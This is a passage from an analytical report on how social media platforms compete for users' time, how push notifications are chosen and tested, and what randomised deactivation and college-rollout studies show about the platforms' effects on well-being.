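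TikTok's arrival in the United States provides evidence about where people find time for a new platform. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were spending 17–26% less time on Facebook because of it. For someone who had used Facebook for 40 minutes a day, that is about 10 minutes at most. The TikTok users in Aridor's study averaged 51 minutes a day on the app. Much of that time therefore probably came from outside Facebook, including from other platforms.

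Meta still thought the loss serious enough to rebuild its apps. It added Reels, its copy of TikTok's short videos, and spent about $4 billion on the feature in 2024. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on posts from friends. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that the companies "fight for basis points", or hundredths of a per cent. A rival can therefore change a platform's design without taking most of its users' time. The judge treated Reels as a sign of healthy competition, but Harris could cite it as an example of the race for attention he describes.

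The judge acknowledged that a ban or an outage removes an app completely, whereas the test in competition law is what people would do if an app became slightly worse. In October 2026 the FTC asked an appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has urged the court not to, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the two sides still disagree about how users behave.

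### Total time over the years

Over longer periods, the total attention available to platforms has not been fixed. Goodman and colleagues cite a survey in which the average American internet user's time online rose from 9.4 hours a week in 2001 to 22.5 in 2018. These figures cover all time online, not just social media, but social media platforms barely existed in 2001.

Part of that growth can't happen again, because 91% of Americans owned a smartphone by 2024, up from 35% in 2011. But total time on social media could stop growing without being fixed. Platforms might be getting better at holding people's attention while people get better at resisting. Total use could then stay at two hours a day for years, but it would rise as soon as people's resistance weakened. So a company deciding whether to add autoplay can't use a flat trend to predict how autoplay would change the total.

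### When companies would welcome a common limit

Suppose two platforms, A and B, each choose between a restrained design and an insistent one with autoplay, endless scrolling and frequent notifications. If they choose the same design and draw no time from elsewhere, each gets 30 minutes a day from the average user. An insistent platform gains 20 minutes against a restrained one, but the insistent design costs a platform the equivalent of 4 minutes' revenue in engineering, complaints and lawsuits. All the numbers are invented. Each cell in the table gives A's result and then B's, in minutes after costs.

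If insistence only moves time between the platforms, all 20 minutes come from the rival:

| | B restrained | B insistent |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 30, 30 | 10, 46 |
| A insistent | 46, 10 | 26, 26 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by being insistent, and the same goes for B. They end up with 26 each, although both would have 30 if they were restrained. Neither can afford to stop alone, but both would welcome a law that stopped them together. (If insistence cost nothing, they would have 30 either way and wouldn't care about the law.)

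Now suppose that 10 of the 20 minutes come from the rival and 10 from sleep or friends:

| | B restrained | B insistent |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 30, 30 | 20, 46 |
| A insistent | 46, 20 | 36, 36 |

Both companies are again insistent, but now they prefer this outcome because each gets 36 instead of 30. Their users lose 20 minutes a day of sleep or time with other people, and both companies would lobby against a limit.

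More generally, companies welcome a common limit only if

cost of insistence > minutes gained × (1 − share taken from the rival)

If the gain is 20 minutes and the cost is 4, a limit would hurt the platforms unless at least 80% of the gain came from the rival. Goodman and colleagues put diversion to other companies at 14% for Facebook and 32% for Instagram. If gained time comes from the same places that lost time goes to, Meta would welcome a limit only if the cost of insistence exceeded 86% of the gain for Facebook, or 68% for Instagram. Large legal settlements might raise the cost that far for features aimed at teenagers, but it is hard to see what would do so for adults.

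Meta's call for rivals to adopt the same limits for teenagers, which a later section covers, does not show that the companies are trapped, because a company that already has to be restrained will want its rival restrained too, wherever the time comes from. With its rival also restrained, Platform A would go from 10 to 30 minutes if all the time came from the rival, and from 20 to 30 if half did.

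### Why weakening a dominant platform can make feeds worse

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, described earlier, competition makes services worse when users have no attention to spare and better when they do. The diversion experiments suggest that users do have attention to spare, since so much of their time moves between social media and other activities. That favours more competition, but Banchio and colleagues describe how competition could still increase harmful content, even when one platform gains time per user without taking any from its rival.

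An earlier section described their model for a platform without rivals. With competition, a dominant platform and a rival both want the aware users, who take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and the naive ones, who ignore it. The model makes these assumptions:

- If both platforms show the same share of harmful content, every user prefers the dominant one.
- The companies choose their shares of harmful content at the same moment. Users then join one platform or neither.
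- A feed with no harmful content is better for users than no platform, and a feed with nothing else is worse.
- Revenue rises with the time people spend. That time depends only on the feed of the platform they have joined, so it has no fixed total.

The main version has no network effects, but Banchio and colleagues report that the results also hold with network effects and when people can use both platforms.

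In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 users were aware. A company without a rival chose the milder feed, which earned $400 from everyone, because the harshest feed would have earned $350 from the naive users alone. With a rival, the company can keep the aware users only if its feed is at least as good for them as the best one the rival could offer. The better the rival, the milder that feed has to be and the less it earns.

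| Rival | Earnings from a feed that keeps everyone | Earnings from the harshest feed | The company's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $350 | Keep everyone |
| Weak | $380 | $350 | Keep everyone, with a milder feed |
| Stronger | $340 | $350 | Give up on the aware users |

The weak rival helps all 1,000 users, even though none of them joins it. Suppose a regulator strengthens the rival, perhaps by making the dominant company share its data. Keeping the aware users then becomes too expensive, so the dominant company shows the naive users its most harmful feed. The aware users move to the rival, and because they have nowhere better to go, it adds harmful content until they are barely willing to stay.

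That outcome isn't stable, because the dominant company could now win the aware users back with a slightly better feed. Banchio and colleagues find that both companies keep varying what they show, and that the dominant one sometimes shows only harmful content. In their numerical example, the average share of harmful content on both platforms jumps when the dominant company no longer keeps all users, and keeps rising as the rival improves.

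The effect of competition therefore depends on how many users are aware. In another of their examples, the dominant platform shows only harmful content if fewer than 8% are aware, and strengthening the rival then helps nobody. If more than 14% are aware, the dominant platform moderates its feed and keeps all users. These thresholds come from numbers chosen for illustration, not from data about real users. For moderation to keep all users, the dominant platform's advantage must also be large enough that naive users stay when it shows them less of the content that attracts them.

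In the model, both platforms may show no harmful content if they are equally good and enough users are aware. This never happens while one platform has an advantage, so the findings are not a general defence of monopoly. Banchio and colleagues conclude that regulators should combine help for rivals with warnings to users and limits on harmful content.

Splitting up a company could also leave users with more advertisements. Goodman and colleagues modelled what would happen if Meta had to sell Instagram. Separate companies would lose users to each other, which would give them a reason to show fewer advertisements. But a single owner also has a reason to show fewer, because more advertisements on one app lower the price of those on the other. Under one assumption about how readily advertisers switch, a split would raise ad load by 3.7% on Facebook and 9.8% on Instagram. At best, users would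 gain almost nothing. Meta employed these economists in the case, so its opponents may doubt the estimates, but the two effects do work in opposite directions.

### How much of the case against advertising needs a fixed total

The total time people spend on social media isn't fixed, although the day is finite. Each platform takes some of its users' time from other platforms, but probably not most of it.

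The basic case against advertising doesn't depend on platforms competing for a fixed amount of attention. An advertiser pays as much for a minute taken from sleep as for one taken from TikTok. In a model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, even a monopolist can profit from harmful but engaging content. If much of the time users spend on a platform comes from outside social media, the critics' case is in one respect stronger, because the platform can then raise its revenue in ways that leave its users worse off, even without pressure from rivals.

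The race Harris describes requires platforms to take only enough time from one another to make each company respond, as Meta did to TikTok. The evidence supports a race of that kind, but it gives much less support to the idea that the companies are trapped and would all prefer a truce. That would be true only if nearly all the time gained by an insistent design came from rivals, or if the design cost almost as much as it earned. Otherwise, a truce would lose the companies money, and regulators probably could not count on them to propose one soon.

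## Smartphones and push notifications

When people used social media mainly on computers, a company had to wait for them to sit down and open its site, or hope that they would notice an email. A smartphone keeps the platform within reach all day, and push notifications let the company prompt a visit at any time. Much of the time that platforms gain probably comes from activities other than social media, and phones let people use them during meals, in lessons and at bedtime. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% of smartphone owners say they used their phones during their most recent social activity.

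A platform can send fewer notifications, but it can't stop people from carrying phones. Researchers disagree about whether a phone distracts its owner just by lying on the table. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes studies in which a visible phone weakened attention or memory, and others that found no effect or had inconsistent results. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses as showing a small effect.

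### From a cousin's video to the lock screen

When a woman's cousin posts a holiday video on Instagram, Meta's software determines whether to notify her. According to Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, the software chooses notifications, such as those for suggested posts, by predicting what she is most likely to engage with. It sends most of these immediately, but sends less urgent ones when she is most likely to respond. Notifications about messages, comments and account security are handled separately.

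Meta's servers then pass the notification to Apple's delivery service if she has an iPhone, or usually to Google's if she has an Android phone. The notification carries a code that identifies Instagram on her phone. The delivery service forwards it over a connection that the phone keeps open for all its apps, so Instagram doesn't have to be running. The phone's operating system checks her settings, then either lights up the lock screen, adds the notification silently or holds it for later.

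| Step | Who can stop the notification |
|---|---|
| Meta selects it | Meta, by not sending it; the woman, through Instagram's own settings |
| Apple or Google delivers it | Apple or Google, by cutting off an app that breaks their rules |
| The phone displays it | The woman, by refusing the app permission or silencing the phone; the phone maker, through the default settings |

Blocking an app at the second step would also block messages from a user's friends, so it is more practical to reduce notifications at the first and third steps. iPhone apps need the user's permission to send notifications, and Android apps have needed it since 2022. But a user who agrees because she wants her friends' messages may also get suggested videos, unless she finds the setting that controls them separately.

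In 2023 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, recorded the phone use of about 200 people aged 11 to 17 and found that half of them received 237 or more notifications a day from all apps, not just social media. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) found that participants received far more notifications than they thought, and wanted only about half as many as they thought they received.

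### When sending pays today and loses over a year

The simplest way to choose notifications is to predict whether the user will open them. Facebook's software uses how often she has opened earlier notifications from the same person or group, and how long ago she last viewed her notifications, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

A company that considers only whether a user will open a notification right away will always send it. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, a paper from Twitter, explain that users can't open a notification they never receive, so even a tiny chance that they will open it favours sending. The drawbacks come later, when users learn to ignore the app's notifications, switch them off or delete the app. Companies therefore add rules, such as a daily limit or a minimum predicted chance of opening.

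Openings are also a poor measure of what the company gains. Meta (2022) noticed that Instagram was sending many of its daily digests, which list new posts in the short-lived "stories" format, to people who would have seen the stories anyway. It began to predict the extra visits instead:

extra visits = chance of a visit if notified − chance of a visit if not

To estimate how many extra visits notifications cause, Meta randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications and compared what people did. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) describes a rule that sends a notification if a weighted sum of the predicted extra visits and the predicted chance of a click exceeds a threshold. The company raises the threshold when it wants to send fewer notifications.

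To include the cost of people switching notifications off, a company could use

value of sending = extra visits now − chance she switches off × visits lost afterwards

In an invented example, a platform is about to notify a million people about a video. Each has a 10% chance of opening the notification, but most who open it would have visited that day anyway. The notification raises the chance of a visit from 60% to 62%. One person in 1,000 will be so irritated that she switches off all the app's notifications. She will then miss the useful ones too, and make 50 fewer visits over the next year.

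| What the company counts | Result of sending |
|---|---|
| Openings today | 100,000 |
| Extra visits today | 20,000 |
| Extra visits after two weeks, minus lost ones | About 18,000 |
| Extra visits after a year, minus lost ones | −30,000 |

At 2 cents a visit, the company gains $400 today but is $600 worse off after a year. The losses overtake the gain after about five months, so a two-week test would make the notification look like a success. The company would break even over the year if only 400 people switched off, instead of 1,000. The right decision therefore depends on whether 4 or 10 people in every 10,000 switch off, which is hard to measure.

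### What companies found when they sent fewer

In research at Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues found that people who had just opened several notifications in a row were more likely than usual to open the next one, while people who had ignored several were less likely to. If notifications partly cause this pattern, sending a dull one today makes people less likely to open one tomorrow. The researchers didn't know how much of the pattern was causal, so they built versions of a sending rule, each assuming a different share. They tested these for 33 days against Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification if its predicted chance of being opened was high enough.

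| Rule, compared with Twitter's existing one | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to the usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, with the limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| New rule, assuming 20% is causal, limit raised by two | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| New rule, assuming 40% is causal, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
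| New rule, assuming 60% is causal, limit raised by one | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues preferred the version that sent 5.8% fewer notifications and slightly increased daily users. But sending every notification increased daily users more, and a manager judged on that number would have chosen to do so. The test couldn't show whether sending them all would backfire, because the number of people who kept notifications on barely changed under any rule, and people change that setting too rarely for a month-long test to measure the effect well.

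Facebook ran a longer experiment, lasting more than a year, which its analytics team described in a 2022 post, *Notifications: Why less is more*. The company filtered out notifications that it considered irrelevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that time spent fell at first, but after a year had risen above that of the comparison group. Advocates of better design would expect this pattern, which suggests that a company willing to wait long enough can interrupt people less and earn more.

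One reason for caution is that the result comes from the company itself, which had an obvious interest in publishing a success. Sigerson and colleagues also give the direction of the changes but not their size, and an eventual gain of 0.1% would mean something different from one of 5%. People in the experiment ended up spending more time on Facebook, so even if they liked the change, the result is weak evidence that their use became less compulsive.

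The result may also be unusual. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most of the experts thought that effects seldom change direction over time, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. In a Pinterest test, badges (the small marks on an app's icon that show there is something new) increased daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

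Newer evidence is more about choosing notifications better than about sending fewer. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes multiplying a possible notification's score by a number below 1 if it resembles a recent one. Suppose a notification about a friend's story scores 0.08, but the last notification was also about a story (multiply by 0.7) and from the same friend (multiply by 0.5). The score falls to 0.028, so Instagram instead sends a notification about someone else's video, which scores 0.05. Meta reports that Instagram now sends significantly fewer notifications a day and that people open a larger share of them, but it gives no figures. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, software that chose videos and creators for notifications more accurately raised daily users by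 0.181%.

Meta's switch to predicting extra visits also let Instagram send substantially fewer digests with no fall in engagement, because the people who stopped getting them visited anyway. The remaining digests went to those whose behaviour they were most likely to change. Someone trying to use Instagram less may look like an excellent person to notify, because she rarely visits without a prompt. The people who most want to stay away could therefore be interrupted as often as before, even if Instagram sends fewer notifications in total.

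### What happens to people who get fewer notifications

Fitz and colleagues ran the most informative trial of notification timing. They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India, mostly employed men, and installed an app that controlled notifications from all their other apps. After a normal week, the app spent two weeks delivering each person's notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or never. People could still open any app to check for anything urgent.

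The table compares two of these groups with people who got notifications as usual, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Three batches a day | No notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| Mood | +0.49 | −0.07 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing out, related to the phone | +0.43 | +0.60 |
| Unlocking the phone | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Differences of 0.30 or less could easily be due to chance. People who got their notifications in three batches unlocked their phones about 37 times a day, compared with 57 for those with normal delivery. Hourly batches made almost no difference except that people felt less interrupted. None of the schedules measurably changed depression or people's sense that they used their phones too much.

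These effects are large for such a small change, which is a reason to run a second trial. Each group had only about 60 people, and Fitz and colleagues left out another 108 who hadn't answered enough surveys. They also tested 28 outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. But chance alone would produce only one or two apparent effects, and the group that got notifications in three batches differed from the normal-delivery group on 12 outcomes.

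Switching notifications off altogether has helped little. In a randomised trial with 205 people, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports that a week without notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they used them. Participants felt no less distracted and no more in control, and their fear of missing out increased, though checking felt less habitual. These results match those for the group in India that got no notifications, and they are evidence against the view that notifications cause most phone use.

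Shorter, less strict experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Silence Your Phones*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) linked notifications to inattention and hyperactivity in people without a diagnosis. Participants could turn the sound back on when they needed it, and Fitz and colleagues think this may explain why silence helped them. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), people went without notifications for 24 hours. More than half afterwards reduced the number they received, though they often kept those from messaging apps.

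People may check their phones more often when the phones are silent. Penn State reported that iPhone users checked their phones an average of 98.2 times a day on silent and 52.9 times with sound and vibration on. One explanation is that people who fear missing out check more often when no sound or vibration alerts them to messages. But the study followed 138 people for four days and let them choose their own settings, and only 8.7% chose silence (Medical Xpress, 2022). The higher figure therefore comes from about 12 people, who may have turned off the sound because they were always looking at the screen anyway. The randomised trials found no such increase.

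In a more drastic test, Castelo and colleagues asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone owners to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls, texts and the internet on other devices. Half started at once, and the other half started two weeks later and served as a comparison group. In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

Castelo and colleagues pooled both groups and found improvements of 0.45 in well-being, 0.56 in mental health and 0.23 in a computer test of sustained attention. These figures look larger than they would if calculated as in the trial in India, because each is the change within people divided by how much those changes varied. Comparing the two groups over the first two weeks gives improvements of roughly 0.3 standard deviations in well-being and 0.4 in mental health. Mood, which people reported by text message,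 was 0.33 standard deviations higher with the internet blocked. People also said they spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors.

That is still a substantial benefit, but the participants were unusual. Most (83%) were motivated to use their phones less, and about a third dropped out before the last survey. They knew what the researchers were studying, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to, although expectation is less likely to have affected the attention test. Castelo and colleagues note that depression symptoms improved by more than the average effect of antidepressants, but warn that their participants differ from those in clinical studies. Antidepressant trials also compare the drug with a placebo, and this trial had no equivalent.

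The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from losing social media, because the block also removed news, games, shopping and work email. Together with the null result in *Beyond the Buzz*, the trial's result suggests that constant internet access matters more than notifications.

### Whether platforms or phone makers could fix it

Platforms can probably stop sending their least useful notifications while losing few users and little revenue. In Twitter's test, cutting 13% of notifications reduced daily users by at most 0.34%, and probably reduced revenue by less, since people who come only when prompted are likely to leave sooner. But a cut of that size would do little for users. If 30 of a teenager's 237 daily notifications come from one app, cutting 13% of that app's notifications would spare her about four interruptions a day.

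The trial in India suggests that a more useful change would be to deliver notifications about suggested posts in two or three batches a day while letting messages through at once. Instagram already handles the two separately, so this should be technically easy. However, none of these companies' experiments tested it, and it would probably cost the companies more than dropping the notifications people ignore, because it would also delay the ones people act on. Staff may also resist because of how their work is judged. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how a team judged on whether people are active after seven days could raise that number by sending a notification every seven days.

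Phone makers are in a better position in two respects. They can group notifications from every app at once, as Fitz and colleagues did with a single Android app, so no platform loses its place on the lock screen to a rival. Apple also earns most of its money by selling devices, and loses little if people open Instagram less often. (Google has more at stake, because it owns YouTube and sells advertising.)

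iPhones have offered scheduled batches since 2021, but their owners have to turn them on, and few people change such settings. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta documents from 2022, quoted in a court case, in which young users called it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. Batches would therefore reach most people only if phone makers made them the default. Legal limits on notifications to teenagers, which a later section covers, are another way to change the default.

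A phone maker would still depend on the platforms to label their notifications honestly, because a phone can't easily tell a cousin's urgent message from a suggested video. The maker could punish false labels through its app store rules. But changing notifications can't easily reduce how often people pick up their phones for other reasons. In Castelo and colleagues' study, participants had volunteered to block the internet and mostly wanted to use their phones less, yet only about a quarter kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days.

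## Whether using the platforms makes people worse off

Castelo and colleagues' trial blocked all internet access on people's phones, so judging a single platform requires a narrower test. The cheapest method is to ask people how much they use the platform and how they feel, which researchers have done hundreds of times. Heavy social media users tend to be more anxious and depressed, but the platforms may not be the cause.

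Heavy users of an app can be more depressed than other people even if the app has no effect on anyone's mood. In an invented survey of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Of the lonely ones, 40% are depressed and 60% use the app heavily, compared with 10% and 20% of the other 800. Because lonely teenagers are more prone to both, 64 of the 280 heavy users are depressed (23%), compared with 96 of the 720 others (13%). The bias can also run the other way. If cheerful, sociable people used the app most, a harmful app could look harmless in a survey.

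Following the same people over time controls for differences between them that stay fixed, but not for those that change. For example, a student whose girlfriend leaves him may be sadder than he was last month and also have more free evenings for scrolling. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, tested such methods against a large randomised experiment. They analysed the experiment's data as if it came from an ordinary survey, first comparing users with one another and then following each user over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

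### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign people to leave the platform or stay, so the lonely and the newly single end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the best-known early one, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). From a sample of 1,637 Facebook users, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations (SD), and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

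The 2025 paper describes an experiment about 20 times larger, run before the 2020 presidential election. Meta put invitations at the top of people's feeds, and the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of the five extra weeks. Before and after, the researchers asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

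Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Chance is very unlikely to explain the Facebook result. The Instagram result is less certain because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, mostly political ones, and after they adjusted for the number of tests, it no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The researchers accepted only people willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, which excluded those who value it most and perhaps many who feel unable to stop. Because participants knew whether they had left, those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. Both groups deactivated their accounts for a time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

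Earlier experiments mostly found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues identified seven in which people stayed off social media for at least a week. The average effect, giving more weight to the more precise studies, was 0.11 SD. The largest was 0.47, in a trial of 140 people, and the smallest was 0.02, in a trial of 151. Trials of that size can't measure effects this small, and striking results are easier to publish.

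A worldwide experiment should be less open to that suspicion. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, hundreds of collaborators are testing what happens when people reduce their social media use, after pilots with 894 people in three countries. They chose a format in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before anyone collects the main data, so an unremarkable result should be as likely to be published as a striking one. They scheduled the data collection to run throughout 2026.

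### What an effect of 0.06 means

The table shows the effects in ordinary terms. It assumes that people's moods follow a bell curve and that leaving a platform shifts everyone's mood by the same amount. Before anyone leaves, the middle person is happier than 50 people in 100, and 100 people in 1,000 are in the unhappiest tenth.

| | Effect (SD) | Middle person is now happier than | People per 1,000 still as unhappy as the original unhappiest tenth |
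|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 | 51.6 in 100 | 93 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 | 52.4 in 100 | 90 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 53.6 in 100 | 85 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020, women aged 18–24 | 0.111 | 54.4 in 100 | 82 |
| Average psychological treatment | 0.27 | 60.6 in 100 | 60 |

The last row comes from a review of 419 trials of treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. Leaving Facebook did about 22% as much good as the average treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The typical effect in the 2020 experiment was equivalent to 4 people in 100 answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

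Other comparisons make the effects look smaller or larger. In the same sample, Republicans were happier than Democrats by 0.48 SD, eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. But people's mood fell by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and leaving either platform offset about half of that drop or more.

Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine, concluded that the experiment gave little evidence that social media hurts its users. It also mentioned that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, which is a reason to look closely, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. Reason is right that the average effect is small. But leaving Facebook costs much less than a course of therapy, and small harms to individuals can add up when billions of people use the product.

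### When a whole college joins

An experiment that takes one person off Facebook leaves that person's friends on it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) instead studied what happened when whole communities joined. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the public. The paper combines Facebook's starting dates at 775 colleges, most of them taken from archived copies of the site's front page, with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

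Braghieri and colleagues compared changes instead of levels. Suppose that 25% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 28% afterwards, while at a second college, still without Facebook, the share goes from 22% to 23%. Subtracting the second college's rise from the first's gives an estimated effect of two percentage points. The colleges can start with different rates of depression, but the estimate would be misleading if depression had already been rising faster at the first one, so they checked for such differences and tried several other ways of making the comparison.

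"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The students most at risk of mental illness, based on age, sex and other fixed characteristics, were affected most. They also reported more diagnoses of depression, more therapy and more use of antidepressants. The effect grew the longer students had access to Facebook, at least over the first two and a half years.

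Braghieri and colleagues think that Facebook hurt students by making them compare themselves with their peers. The effect was larger for students with more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much others drank, but not about others' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

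A critical commentary, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), objects that the site at the time had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. This makes the study a doubtful guide to Instagram today, but the missing feed is relevant to the dispute about business models. Without a feed there was no engagement-based ranking or infinite scroll, yet students apparently felt worse just from seeing more of their classmates' social lives. At least some of the harm may therefore come with any large social network, though ranking could still add to it.

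### Meta's own experiment

Meta also ran a deactivation experiment, which became public through a lawsuit. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), American school districts suing the company quoted internal documents about a 2020 project with the survey firm Nielsen, code-named Mercury. After a week without Facebook, participants said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The districts allege that Meta then cancelled the project and told Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

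Accounts of the project differ. The Jakarta Post (2025) described it as covering Instagram as well as Facebook. *Mountains of Evidence*, by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch on After Babel, dates it to 2019 and describes a planned month of deactivation. It attributes the one-week result to pilot tests.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to the filing, staff internally blamed the "existing media narrative", presumably meaning that participants expected to feel better without Facebook because they had so often heard it was bad for them. One researcher disagreed and insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. The staff's objection is reasonable and applies to some extent to every deactivation experiment, but it doesn't apply to the college study, in which students filled in a general health survey that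 never mentioned Facebook.

The documents behind the filing weren't public when the filing appeared, so outsiders couldn't express Meta's result in standard deviations to compare it with the others. The result was in the same direction as those academics had already published. The episode is stronger evidence about whether Meta can be trusted to report on its own products than about whether using them makes people worse off.

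### Why people stay on apps that make them feel worse

Participants in the 2018 experiment felt better without Facebook, yet they wanted money to leave it, and the main sample included people who asked for as much as $102 for the month. Economists normally treat that price as a measure of consumer surplus, on the reasoning that someone who wants $102 to give up a free service must be getting at least that much out of it. There are two good reasons to doubt that inference.

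People may use an app more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American smartphone owners. For three weeks, they paid some participants to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day and were still using the apps less several weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that much of their use was habit. Others received no payment, only a tool for setting their own daily limits. People who always did what they had planned would have no use for such a tool, but this group cut its use by about 16%.

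From these responses, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. For someone who uses them two hours a day, that is about 37 minutes they wouldn't have chosen in advance. The estimate depends on a model of how people form habits, and it includes time in web browsers, which people use for much besides social media. It also doesn't show whether the ad-funded business model is responsible, since people also consume more than they planned of products that aren't funded by ads, such as biscuits.

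The other reason is that leaving a platform by yourself is different from everyone leaving it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how much the students would pay, or want to be paid, to have everyone deactivate, themselves included. The researchers backed the questions with real money. In the 2023 working paper, the average student wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok by themselves and $47 to deactivate Instagram, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

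These answers are consistent if staying off a popular app hurts more than using it. Suppose a student would be $10 a month worse off on an app that everyone uses than in a world without it. If she quits while her friends stay, she misses the jokes and the invitations, and is $60 a month worse off than in that world. She would need $50 a month to quit alone, but would pay $10 a month to make the app disappear. With 1,000 students like her, the usual measure of consumer surplus would put the app's benefit at $50,000 a month, although together they would be $10,000 a month better off without it.

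A deactivation experiment can go wrong in the same way. It would show that this student is worse off when she leaves, and a researcher might conclude the app is good for her. The college study avoids the problem because Facebook reached nearly everyone at a college at about the same time. That may partly explain why its estimate is higher than the 2025 one, though the students were also younger and the site was different.

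The trap comes from network effects, so changing the business model wouldn't necessarily remove it. The student in the example would pay up to $50 a month to subscribe to an app that she wishes nobody had invented.

### The dispute over adolescents

The largest deactivation experiment included only adults, and the college study included only undergraduates, so the most heated part of the debate, about younger teenagers, relies on weaker evidence. Haidt and Rausch distinguish between whether social media is safe and whether it caused the rise in teenage mental illness. They have answered their critics partly by reinterpreting the studies those critics favour.

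Sceptics cite a 2022 review of 226 correlational studies, by Hancock and colleagues, as evidence that the link between social media and well-being is trivial. In After Babel, Haidt and Rausch reply that averages across such studies combine too many kinds of use, outcomes and groups of people, and that the link is much larger for heavy social media use, for depression or anxiety, and for adolescent girls.

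Averaging can hide a real link. If the correlation is 0.20 for girls' depression and zero in three other comparisons, the average is 0.05. But a researcher who looks through many subgroups will find some large correlations by chance. A larger correlation among girls also doesn't show that social media causes their depression, since lonely girls may turn to Instagram more than lonely boys do.

The experiments are harder to dismiss. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 SD, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch prefer a 2025 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found that sustained reductions in use improved well-being by about 0.22 SD on average. Duration could explain some of the difference, because people who give up an app for a day may mainly notice that they miss it.

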